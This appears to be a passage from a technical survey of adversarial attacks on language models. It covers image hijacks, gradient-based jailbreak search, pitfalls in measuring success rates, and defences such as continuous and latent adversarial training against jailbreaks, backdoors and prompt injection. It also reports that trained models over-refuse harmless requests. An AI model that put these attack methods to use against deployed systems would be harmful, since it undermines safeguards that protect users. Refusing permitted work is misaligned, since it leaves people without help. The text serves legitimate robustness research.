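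A third possibility is to edit individual characters. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (2018) describes a gradient-based search that can be given different goals by changing only the loss. The search removes a word from the translation by raising that word's loss. Replacing the word is harder because the search also has to make another word more probable.

### Image inputs to language models

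By 2023, some language models accepted images as well as text. A vision network turns the image into vectors, and the language model processes them together with the token embeddings. An attacker can therefore attack the model through a continuous input, without finding real words.

To compare the two routes, Carlini and colleagues first tested whether text optimisers could find solutions they knew existed. They took fragments of Wikipedia text and used brute force to find preceding contexts that made GPT-2 continue in a rare way. For example, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but a closing bracket can follow if the context has just opened one. They then ran two optimisers to search for a context that produced each rare continuation.

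| Optimiser | Solved with the original number of tokens | Solved with ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| ARCA, which changes tokens one at a time | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA, which optimises probability vectors | 3.1% | 9.5% |

Every problem had a known solution, so the failures came from the search. An optimiser's failure to find a harmful text input is therefore weak evidence that no such input exists. Optimising images against the same kind of target loss produced the chosen output in every reported test on several open models, including some with safety training.

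Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, asked whether one image could control a model's answers to many different questions. They summed the target loss over a large set of user instructions and optimised a single image for all of them:

minimise over x: Σ L(x, instruction, target), summed over the instructions

Here the image is optimised instead of the weights, and the instructions are its training set. Bailey and colleagues therefore tested the image on 1,000 instructions that they had not used to optimise it. In one experiment, the model had to answer every instruction with the same fixed sentence, and only an exact match counted.

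| What the optimiser could change | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Every pixel, by up to 2 of 255 brightness steps | 0% |
| Every pixel, by up to 4 steps | 94% |
| Every pixel, by up to 8 steps | 99% |
| One fixed patch covering 7% of the image | 95% |
| 32 text tokens, without an image | 13.5% |

Rounding to whole brightness levels moves each pixel by at most half a step, much less than the four steps that were enough for a 94% success rate. The text optimiser could choose any tokens and still did far worse. But the exact-match rule exaggerates the difference, because most of the text optimiser's outputs contained the target sentence followed by extra tokens.

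The target can be a set of next-token distributions instead of a fixed string. Bailey and colleagues also optimised an image to have the same effect as a written instruction to treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome. They ran the model with that instruction and used its full next-token distributions as targets. This is similar to distillation, except that the image is optimised instead of a student model. Full distributions helped because the instruction doesn't change the answers to most ordinary questions, so the text of those answers alone would carry little information about it.

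With the best image, the model answered 85% of 20 test questions as if the tower had moved, compared with none for an ordinary image. It also placed the tower beside the Tiber, which the instruction doesn't mention. Optimising an input can therefore change how a model answers related questions, as well as make it repeat a sentence.

### Prompt tuning solves the same problem for useful ends

Developers also optimise inputs to make a frozen model better at a task. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put a few trainable vectors P in front of each input X and adjusted only these vectors to maximise

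p(Y | P, X; θ)

where Y is the correct answer. They used the model's standard cross-entropy loss. This is the same minimisation problem that Bailey and colleagues solved with an image, except that the targets are correct answers to a set of examples.

The developer can feed these vectors, known as a soft prompt, directly into the model, so they never have to be converted into words. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to efficient fine-tuning, describes the method as turning a discrete search for the best prompt into a continuous one. Lester and colleagues could not interpret most of what the vectors encoded, much as an optimised image often looks like noise.

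Prompt tuning matched ordinary fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, with the largest model tested, T5 with 11 billion parameters. A prompt of five vectors has only 20,480 numbers. Smaller models did worse with prompt tuning than with fine-tuning. Most of them needed more than one vector to do well, while the largest model gave strong results with just one.

Two later experiments tested how much text a single vector can make a model write. In *Memory Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2025) used the target loss to train one vector per passage, with passages from a technical blog and a Spanish university website. The table shows how many of 20 passages in each set the frozen model reproduced exactly.

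| Model | Blog, about 23 tokens | Blog, about 213 tokens | Website, about 237 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (137 million parameters) | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17 | 7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The larger models also have longer input vectors, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the model's ability from the effect of giving the optimiser more numbers to adjust.

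*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) tested how much text a single optimised vector can encode. With one vector, Llama 3.1 8B predicted passages of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% accuracy under teacher forcing. For random words, the limit was 792 tokens. But the vector reduced total cross-entropy by a similar amount in both cases, about 4,900 bits for book text and 4,500 bits for random words. The model can already partly predict ordinary text, so the vector has to supply less information per token. The limit therefore depends more on how surprising the target is to the model than on its length.

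Text inputs also have a limit that better optimisers can't remove. Each token from a vocabulary of 128,256 conveys at most 17 bits. There are far fewer possible 20-token inputs than 100-token outputs, and greedy decoding gives each input only one output, so most random 100-token targets have no 20-token input that produces them. Short, plausible targets are much less affected because the model already gives them a reasonable probability.

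### Gradients, queries and transfer

To compute these gradients, the attacker needs the model's parameters and must backpropagate to the input. This is easy with open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and developers can do it with their own models. Ordinary users of a closed model see only its outputs, so they can't compute the gradients directly.

An attacker without access to gradients can search for an adversarial input by querying the model repeatedly. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) made a speech classifier output their chosen label in 87% of attempts without knowing its parameters or architecture. However, a single label is a much simpler target than a sentence.

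The other option is to optimise an input on an accessible model and then use it on a different one, which is called transfer. Chen and colleagues had some success transferring altered photographs between two captioning systems. When they made larger changes to the photographs, the second system's captions were almost as similar to the targets as the two systems' captions for the same unaltered photograph were to each other. But both systems had the same type of image network and the same training data, and a caption only had to be similar to the target to count as transfer.

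Bailey and colleagues required the model to write an exact sentence, and none of their images transferred between two models with different designs, in either direction. They then optimised one image on two models at once. It succeeded on 99.8% of instructions with one and 80.6% with the other, but on none with a third model left out of the optimisation. The target loss on the third model fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4, so the image did make the target sentence slightly more likely.

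## Does a low loss on the target mean that the attack works?

The target loss gives the exact probability of one output string. An attack's success may depend on something else, such as what the model writes with greedy decoding, whether its answer has the intended meaning, or how often it gives such an answer over many attempts. The loss determines these only in special cases.

### What the loss guarantees under sampling

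Let L be the target loss for an input x, summed over the target's tokens. By the chain rule, the probability that the model samples the target is

P(target | x) = exp(−L)

The probability that the output begins with the target is about 0.90 for a summed loss of 0.1, 0.05 for a loss of 3, and 0.00005 for a loss of 10. If the output also has to stop there, the target must include the end token, which adds its own term to the loss.

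Many systems alter the model's probabilities before sampling. Top-k sampling, for example, keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The formula still holds if the loss uses the altered probabilities, but sampling can't produce the target if any of its tokens falls outside the top k.

If one sample produces the target with probability p, then n independent samples produce it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.05, 14 samples give a slightly better than even chance.

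One teacher-forced pass computes p exactly and is much faster than estimating it by generating text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, calculate that an output with a probability of 0.01 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 300 samples. Reliably estimating a probability of 0.001 takes around 100,000 samples.

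### When greedy decoding produces the target

Suppose that each target token, given the input and the earlier target tokens, is more probable than any other token. Greedy decoding then produces the whole target. The proof is by induction:

1. At the first position, the prefix is the input alone, with or without teacher forcing. Greedy decoding therefore takes the first target token.
2. If greedy decoding has produced the first t − 1 target tokens, its prefix is the same as the teacher-forced one. The model's probabilities are therefore also the same, and greedy decoding takes target token t.

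Conversely, greedy decoding leaves the target at the first position where another token is more probable.

Greedy decoding is guaranteed to produce the target if the summed loss is below 0.693, which is −log 0.5. Each token's loss is then also below 0.693, so every target token has a probability above 1/2 and ranks first at its position. For a target of 20 tokens, this guarantee requires a mean loss below about 0.035.

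The proof also shows that exposure bias cannot interfere while the model is reproducing the target, because the model's own outputs are then the correct prefix. But the loss has no term for anything after the target. If someone wants a story about a ball and uses "The dog chased" as the target, the model may write those words with near certainty and then continue with "the cat". *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the model gave the target opening a probability of more than 60% but did not continue as the opening implied.

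### How an average hides a failure

Optimisation programs often report the mean loss per token, which doesn't show how the loss is distributed across the tokens. The table compares three targets of 20 tokens.

| Probabilities of the target tokens | Mean loss | Probability under sampling | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 each | 0.151 | 0.049 | Produces the target |
| 0.05 for the first, 0.999 for the rest | 0.151 | 0.049 | Fails at the first token if another is more probable |
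| 0.45 each, always the highest | 0.799 | 0.0000001 | Produces the target |

The first two targets have almost the same loss, but greedy decoding is certain to produce the first and very unlikely to produce the second. At the second target's first position, the other tokens share a probability of 0.95, so one of them very likely has more than the target token's 0.05. The third case uses an example from *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), in which the most probable word has a probability of 0.45 at every step. Greedy decoding always writes that word, but sampling would produce all 20 words only about once in 8.6 million attempts.

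Temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens, affects the first two cases differently. Suppose that only one other token is possible at each position. A temperature of 0.5 squares the two probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so 0.86 becomes 0.97 and 0.05 becomes 0.003. The target's probability rises to 0.59 in the first case and falls to 0.003 in the second.

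An optimiser can even lower the loss while making greedy decoding fail. Suppose it moves from the first case in the table to an input that gives the first target token a probability of 0.1 and each of the others 0.9999. The summed loss falls from 3.02 to 2.30 and the target becomes twice as likely under sampling, but greedy decoding will probably choose a different first token. Geisler and colleagues call an objective inconsistent if improving it does not necessarily make the attack more successful. The margin loss from the captioning experiments doesn't have this problem once it reaches its minimum, because every target word is then the model's top choice.

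A wrong token raises the mean loss less when the target is longer. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved that if a transformer copies arbitrarily long pieces of one string of zeros and ones with complete certainty, then for every large enough length there is another such string that it copies wrongly, and the mean loss on these other strings approaches zero as the length grows.

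Veličković and colleagues compared a row of zeros with the same row ending in a one. A model that has copied a long row of zeros tends to end with another zero. If it gives the final one a probability of 0.01, that token has a loss of 4.6 but adds less than 0.005 to the mean loss over 1,000 tokens. They saw this pattern in a small transformer and, with more noise, in Gemma 3 4B. Their formula scores each token after the model's own greedy output instead of the correct prefix. If the model copies all the zeros correctly, the two prefixes are the same, so the teacher-forced loss is misleading in the same way.

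### Evidence from memorised text

Research on memorisation provides real examples with harmless targets. Researchers give a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and compute the probability of the original continuation. The input is ordinary, unoptimised text, but the loss function is the same.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) examines one 50-token continuation in Pythia 12B. Every target token was the model's most likely next token except the 37th, which was the second most likely. Greedy decoding therefore produced a different text from token 37 onward. Top-k sampling produced the target with a probability of 16.2%, or about once in six attempts, which corresponds to a mean loss of only 0.036 per token.

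The target in this example was more probable overall than the greedy output. This can happen because greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which does not guarantee the most probable sequence, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) explains. Suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, and its most probable next word has a probability of 0.3 after "cat" and 0.9 after "dog". Greedy decoding produces the pair that starts with "cat", which has a probability of 0.18, although the pair that starts with "dog" has a probability of 0.36.

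The decoding method affects how much training data a model appears to reproduce. Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 examples from emails in its training data. Greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the continuations, while repeated sampling could reach 9.04%. But greedy decoding can also overstate what users would see. When the researchers counted a continuation only if it had a 99.9% chance of appearing at least once, sampling needed more than 169 attempts per example to match the 1.3% from greedy decoding.

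Exact matching also misses outputs that are nearly the same as the target. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 1 13B gave the original continuation a probability of 0.143. The greedy output was almost the same text and had a probability of 0.148, and a third close variant had 0.067. Together they have a probability of 0.358, so the exact wording accounts for less than half of the chance of getting nearly the same passage.

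Near matches are too numerous to add up directly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than 10¹² sequences differ from a 50-token target in at most two places. Cooper and colleagues used a form of beam search to find the most probable ones, whose total probability is a lower bound on the total for all near matches. When they counted near matches, the share of Wikipedia passages they could extract from OLMo 2 32B rose from 1.42% to 2.57%. In some cases, the exact continuation had zero probability under top-k sampling, which made the target loss infinite, but near matches had a total probability above 0.85, so the model would usually write almost the same text.

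### Exact wording, meaning and repeated samples

An exact match is easy to check, and the target loss directly gives its probability. But neither measure counts responses that express the right meaning in different words.

Checking for meaning requires a judge, which may be a person, a list of keywords or another model. This looser test can count wrong outputs as successes. If the target is "The dog chased the ball", a keyword check for "ball" would also accept "The dog ignored the ball". *COPEX* (2026) scored the same six attacks on four models in two ways, and the average success rate was 76.7% with fixed rules and 83.3% with a language model as judge. The gap can be far larger. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the success rate for one method on one model was 92% by keyword matching, 50% by a trained classifier and 2% by a language-model judge. For another method, the classifier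 gave a lower rate than the language model, 0% compared with 37%.

A judge can also make two equally robust systems look different. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes counted) × α + (share of failures wrongly counted) × (1 − α)

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which α is 0.5 for both systems and the judge is right about 80% of each system's outputs. If the judge counts 90% of the first system's successes and 30% of its failures as successes, the measured rate is 60%. If it counts 76% of the second system's successes and 16% of its failures as successes, the measured rate is 46%. A judge can therefore be equally accurate on two systems while its errors affect their measured rates differently.

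The number of samples can change the result even more, as this table shows for an input with a fixed chance of success per sample.

| Chance of success per sample | At least one success in 50 | Success in all of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | Almost 0% |
| 5% | 92% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 0.1% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 90% |

*The Great Pretender* (2026) warns that reported success rates can drop sharply when an input has to succeed in ten runs instead of one. Allowing many attempts can instead raise the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison of two methods, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% came from the best-scoring of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% from a single response. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time, so the two figures don't show which method is better.

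The average success rate for a single sample doesn't determine the rate over many samples either. If five requests each succeed with a probability of 0.2, their average is the same as if one always succeeded and the other four never did. But after 50 samples of each request, all five in the first set will almost certainly have succeeded at least once, compared with one in the second. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this kind of difference when they varied how the model sampled its output. The single-sample rate stayed at around 20% under most settings, while the rate of at least one success in 49 samples changed considerably.

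### Measuring robustness over many samples

*Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) compared a fixed-target objective with one that needs no target string and encourages varied outputs. The paper tested both on four open models, with either one response to each request or 50, and counted an attack as successful if any response was a success. After the longer of two optimisation runs, the fixed target did better on all four models with one response. With 50 responses, each objective did better on two of the models.

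The number of responses also affected which model looked safer. One model appeared more robust than another with a single response but less robust with 50, because it was more likely to produce rare, severe failures. Hayes and colleagues had found a similar reversal with memorised text. Pythia 1B reproduced more emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B with greedy decoding but fewer with repeated sampling.

A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without the number of responses per request and the decoding method. In a system that millions of people use, even a rare failure will occur often, and a test with one greedy response per request will usually miss it. Testing only one response can also make an objective look ineffective when the objective mainly makes rare outputs more likely.

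Scoring an attack by the best of many responses lets the judge's mistakes accumulate. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failures and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one in 39% of sets of 50 failures. Beyer and colleagues used a judge designed to make few such errors and checked part of their data against human labels. They tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so their comparison of the two objectives may not apply to larger ones.

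### Objectives based on the quality of sampled outputs

Geisler and colleagues optimise an input for the expected score of the model's outputs:

maximise over x: Σ p(y | x) R(y), summed over all possible outputs y

Here R(y) is the score of output y. If R is 1 for the target string and 0 for everything else, the sum is exp(−L), so minimising the target loss is a special case. R could instead measure how well the output works as a poem about the sea. Any suitable poem would then count, including one that nobody thought of as a target.

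The gradient of this objective is the average of R(y) × ∇ log p(y | x) over sampled outputs. The program samples some outputs, scores them, and runs a teacher-forced pass on each to compute how the input affects that output's probability. The method therefore still uses teacher forcing, but with the model's own outputs as the targets.

As in reinforcement learning, the main difficulty is variance. If one output in 100 scores 1 and the rest score 0, a batch of four contains no success 96% of the time, and the estimated gradient is then zero. A fixed target avoids this. However, Geisler and colleagues describe the fixed-target objective as a biased version of theirs, because it always uses the same string regardless of what the model tends to write.

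Subtracting a baseline from each score reduces the variance. In a method called leave-one-out, the baseline for each output is the average score of the others. For scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, the adjusted values are 0.13, 0, 0 and −0.13. The update then makes the best output more likely and the worst one less likely, instead of making all four more likely. But if every output scores 0, the adjusted values are also 0.

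Sampling also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to generate each response token by token and the judge then has to score it. To limit this, Geisler and colleagues used at most four outputs per step. They chose some of these deliberately instead of sampling them all at random, which makes the estimate more stable but means that its average no longer equals the true expected score.

Geisler and colleagues' objective had a higher measured success rate than a fixed target on all five open models in the main comparison. But they scored only the greedy output in these tests, so the results don't show how often sampled outputs would succeed. An optimiser that uses a judge's score can also exploit the judge's mistakes, and they acknowledge that their method depends on the judge's quality.

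### Why a failed search is weak evidence of robustness

A genuine success proves that an effective input exists, but a failure can mean that there is none, that the search missed it, that the target wording was needlessly difficult, or that the test misclassified a success.

In the brute-force tests by Carlini and colleagues, the better text optimiser solved only 11.1% of the problems with known solutions. If someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an effective input exists, a failed search with that success rate should lower their estimate only to 47%. If the search could find 99% of existing solutions, failure should lower it to 1%. Carlini and colleagues therefore argue that an attack should pass tests with known solutions before researchers use it to evaluate robustness.

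Even a search that has worked well on one model may fail on another because of how the second model processes its input. Suppose the two-letter model from the earlier example first rounds x to the nearest whole number. A small change in x now almost never affects the output, so the gradient at x = 0 is zero and gradient descent stays there. But the model still writes "b a" with a probability of 0.84 at x = 2, which someone would soon find by trying a few whole numbers.

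Researchers call this kind of problem gradient masking. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that a defence can stop a simple gradient attack by making the local gradient useless, and advises against using such an attack as the only test. Newer evaluations can have the same weakness. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), attacks on one defence succeeded 2% of the time on a fixed benchmark and 96% of the time under an adaptive search.

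## How is the attack objective used to test and train more robust models?

Developers use the target loss to search their own models for failures before release, and they train the models to resist the inputs this search finds.

### Auditing by optimisation

An attacker usually starts from a chosen output. An auditor may know only what kind of failure to look for, such as a French prompt that the model continues in English. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, therefore search for the input x and the output o together:

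maximise over x and o: φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

The function φ scores the property, here how French x is and how English o is, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is the negative of the target loss, except that the target can now change during the search. This term is a proxy for the condition the auditor cares about, that greedy decoding from x produces o. That condition has no useful gradient, so the program only checks it during the search.

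Their algorithm is ARCA, the token-by-token optimiser that Carlini and colleagues later tested. An output token is both a target and part of the prefix for later tokens, but the gradient with respect to its embedding covers only its effect as a prefix, so it is zero for the last token. ARCA computes the token's effect as a target exactly, because one forward pass gives the probability of every possible token at that position. It uses gradients to estimate the effect on later tokens, then computes the full objective for the most promising candidates. On the French-to-English task, ARCA found examples, while AutoPrompt, an earlier optimiser that ranks tokens by gradient alone, found none.

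ARCA can also search for a prompt that produces a fixed output. When the targets were the names of the 100 serving US senators, it found a prompt that made GPT-2 Large write the name in 72% of attempts, compared with 58% for AutoPrompt. Some of these prompts revealed factual errors, such as a senator assigned to the wrong state, and others revealed outdated facts.

The scoring function must be chosen carefully. Jones and colleagues scored toxicity word by word because the search had found outputs that fooled a neural classifier without being toxic. They also list certifying the absence of a failure as an unsolved problem, so a failed attack or an audit that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the failure is absent.

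### Two nested problems

Adversarial training goes a step further and changes the model. Suppose the developer of a cooking assistant wants it to stay on topic. The unwanted output u is "The dog chased the ball" and the safe output s is "Let's talk about cooking". For a prompt x, the inner problem is to find the permitted perturbation δ that makes the unwanted output most likely:

δ* = the δ that minimises −Σ log p(uₜ | x + δ, u₁, …, uₜ₋₁; θ)

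The outer problem is to update the parameters θ with that perturbation in place. It minimises the sum of three terms:

- **Toward:** −Σ log p(sₜ | x + δ*, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁; θ)
- **Away:** +Σ log p(uₜ | x + δ*, u₁, …, uₜ₋₁; θ)
- **Utility:** −Σ log p(rₜ | q, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁; θ), where q is an ordinary prompt and r is a good answer to it

All four sums use teacher forcing. The dog sentence appears with opposite signs in the inner search and the away term, and supplies both the targets and the prefixes in each. The cooking sentence appears only in the toward term. After each update, the program searches for a new perturbation, because the old one may no longer be the worst.

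The away term can easily dominate training. Its gradient on the logit of an unwanted token is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so the gradient grows as the token becomes less likely, and the term has no lower limit. The toward term fades once the model has learned the safe output. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) saw this in early experiments for *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, and the affected models stopped answering harmless requests. They added a cut-off beyond which the away term has almost no effect.

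### Why perturb embeddings?

The inner search runs throughout training, so the amount of compute it uses matters a great deal. Each step of a search over text has to run a forward pass for each of hundreds of candidate tokens, whereas a step on the embeddings needs one forward and one backward pass.

Xhonneux and colleagues compared their method with R2D2, a 2024 defence by Mazeika and colleagues that searches over text. R2D2 used 2,570 passes to update one adversarial example, while the new method used 20. Over the whole of training, R2D2 used 165.6 million passes, and the two versions of the new method used 0.55 million and 0.23 million. The paper's figure of 299 times less compute refers to the version that used 0.55 million. Shorter training and smaller batches account for part of the reduction.

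The drawback is that the model trains on inputs that nobody can type, and it may use capacity on them while remaining weak against real text. A theoretical analysis, *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026), helps to explain why the protection can carry over to real text, but it covers a simplified linear transformer, so whether the protection carries over in real models has to be tested by experiment.

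### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues kept each perturbation within a small distance of the original embeddings and optimised it for ten steps. They call the version with the three outer terms CAT. A second version, CAPO, needs no utility data. It compares the probabilities of the safe and unwanted outputs, relative to the original model, and penalises any departure from a fixed gap between them, so training stops widening the gap once it is large enough.

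They tested the models on 40 harmful requests that were not in the training set, using attacks made of real text. In the table, "token search" is a gradient-guided search over tokens, and in "rewriting", another language model rephrases the request. The 40 harmless requests are ordinary ones, phrased as commands like the harmful ones. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. All figures are percentages.

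| Model | Token search succeeds | Rewriting succeeds | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70 | 27.5 | 100 | 38.9 |
| with CAT | 5 | 15 | 100 | 38.3 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25 | 40 | 97.5 | 69.4 |
| with CAT | 5 | 40 | 65 | 67.3 |
| with CAPO | 0 | 0 | 90 | 67.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5 | 90 | 100 | 54.3 |
| with CAT | 17.5 | 77.5 | 100 | 50.7 |

Robustness to perturbed embeddings therefore carried over to token search. Fine-tuning Gemma in the same way but without attacks lowered the success of token search by only 2.5 percentage points, so the attacks in training were essential. Protection against rewriting was much less consistent. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attacks and its loss under token search, but their p-value implies only about four data points.

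MMLU scores barely changed, but conversation quality scores fell further, from 5.76 to 4.64 out of 10 for Gemma with CAT. Standard knowledge tests can also miss excessive refusal because they often omit chat formatting. R2D2 had a normal MMLU score of 61.7% but answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when phrased as a polite question, so its refusals depended partly on grammar learned from its training data.

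### Perturbing internal activations

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the perturbation from the input to the network's activations. If f is the part of the model that turns the input into activations and g is the rest, the perturbed model computes g(f(x) + δ) instead of g(f(x + δ)). They reasoned that deeper layers represent more abstract features, so a perturbation there might trigger a whole kind of behaviour rather than one wording. They perturbed four layers, only at the prompt positions, because the inner problem (finding δ) and the outer problem (training the model) score different outputs.

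The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B. Refusal training uses the same toward and away terms without perturbations, and the method in the last column adds perturbations to both embeddings and activations.

| Measure (%) | Original | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token search succeeds | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Rewriting succeeds | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
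| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the activations from that of the embeddings. A test on backdoors gives better evidence for working inside the network. A backdoored model behaves badly when its input contains a secret trigger, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily train on it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained five such models to prefer harmless responses to harmful ones. For one model, a safety score measured with the trigger present rose from −12.9 to −8.7 after ordinary preference training, and to 2.7 when they added latent perturbations. The perturbations can apparently produce an internal state similar to the one the trigger produces, without anyone having to find the trigger.

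Researchers also trained models to forget certain knowledge, with and without latent perturbations. Brief retraining restored 75% of the lost performance in models trained without the perturbations and 60% in those trained with them. Much of the knowledge was therefore still recoverable in both cases.

### Broader tests of the same models

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues argue that these methods search thoroughly around each training prompt but train on too few kinds of prompt. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in text in any order, to write many prompts that fit a given unwanted response. It then perturbs the embeddings of those prompts as CAT does. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B. *MixAT* (2025) combines continuous and text attacks in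 training. XSTest consists of safe requests that superficially resemble unsafe ones.

| Training (%) | Token search succeeds | Generated prompts succeed | Any of five tests succeeds | XSTest answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| CAT | 4 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 | 63.7 |
| Latent | 9 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 | 61.9 |
| MixAT | 4 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 | 61.2 |
| Generated prompts, no perturbation | 20 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 | 64.4 |
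| DAT | 8 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 | 63.9 |

The earlier methods did well against the kind of search they were designed to resist but badly against varied, fluent prompts. DAT's lead is harder to interpret because the same diffusion method generated both its training prompts and the prompts in the test where it gained most. The test used different harmful requests, but its prompts were similar in style to the training prompts. DAT was no better than CAT against token search.

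Two studies report conflicting results from training models on continuous perturbations to resist prompt injection, in which text that a model should treat as data contains instructions. *SecPO* (2026) tried six versions of this training, and attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed text examples. In *Semantic Overlays* (2026), solving for a new embedding perturbation at every training step made a previously successful token search fail on most items, with little loss of usefulness. The studies used different defences and different limits on the perturbation, so neither result settles whether this training is better. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that training against gradient and token-swap attacks didn't reliably help against inserted content.

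### Does the model learn a behaviour or a sentence?

Fixed outputs also leave most prefixes uncovered, as in ordinary teacher-forced training. In the cooking example, no term covers what the model should write after "A puppy". Even after "The dog", the away term only makes "chased" less likely, and the model might write "ran" instead.

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) proved this objection in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*. They showed that two models can have the same training loss and almost the same chance of refusing from the start, even though one always returns to a refusal after a prefix that training didn't cover and the other never does. The proof leaves out generalisation through shared parameters, so it shows only that the loss doesn't guarantee recovery.

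Their measurements suggest that generalisation was limited. After Qwen2.5-14B was trained with DAT, which trains toward a fixed refusal, 99.7% of 100,000 sampled responses to harmful requests were the same sentence. When fixed texts were scored with teacher forcing, the log-probability of the model's usual refusal was 4.0 per token higher than in the original model, while that of refusals worded differently was 45.5 lower. If a response had already begun with something other than the usual refusal, the model rarely returned to refusing, though it produced broken text more often than a harmful answer.

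The remedy is a form of on-policy distillation. The student receives the adversarial prompt, and the teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, receives the original prompt. If K is the KL divergence between their continuations from a given prefix, their probabilities of recovering (ending in a refusal) differ by at most √(K/2). For example, if K = 0.02 and the teacher recovers 90% of the time, the student recovers at least 80% of the time. The bound doesn't help if the teacher also fails to recover.

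| Model and training (%) | Any of five tests succeeds | Most common response | XSTest answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100 | 0.03 | 84.0 | 78.9 |
| DAT | 44 | 99.66 | 50.0 | 77.3 |
| Self-distillation | 14 | 0.01 | 31.2 | 78.2 |
| DAT, then self-distillation | 1 | 99.89 | 35.2 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 100 | 2.37 | 80.0 | 63.8 |
| DAT | 47 | 99.74 | 42.4 | 63.1 |
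| Self-distillation | 8 | 4.75 | 44.0 | 63.3 |

Self-distillation improved the robustness of both models and kept their refusals varied. But the most robust model in the table gave the same refusal almost every time, so repetition isn't necessarily a sign of weakness. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they lack the matched comparisons needed to show that training on the student's own prefixes caused the improvement. Results also depend on how researchers run the tests. Hu and colleagues reported 18% for DAT on Qwen, compared with 44% in the table, and most of the difference comes from the rewriting test.

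*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) avoids imposing a single wording in a simpler way, by training on refusals and helpful answers from the original model rather than from other models.

### The cost in refused harmless requests

MMLU scores changed by less than four percentage points in all these comparisons, so adversarial training mostly preserves general knowledge. But it often makes models refuse more requests. On Qwen, self-distillation reduced the share of XSTest requests answered from 84% to 31%. The trained model objected to ending a computer process, apparently because people call this "killing" it.

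The measured rate of refusals on harmless requests depends strongly on the test. Llama 3 with latent adversarial training answered 99.8% of harmless requests in the original evaluation but 44.4% of XSTest. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that latent adversarial training led to a 99.6% refusal rate on a harder set of harmless requests designed to look harmful. The paper presents its own method's 97.3% refusal rate as better calibrated, but this small difference makes the model little more useful.

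Including ordinary requests in the training limits how often the model refuses safe ones. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues left out ordinary requests in a one-round experiment on Llama, the share of XSTest requests answered fell from 75.6% to zero. The attacks used in training also influence what the model refuses. In *CHASE* (2026), the trained model answered only 24% of safe requests that contained figurative language, but more than 60% of those in factual categories. It refused most often in categories that resembled the fictional and role-play framings common in attacks.

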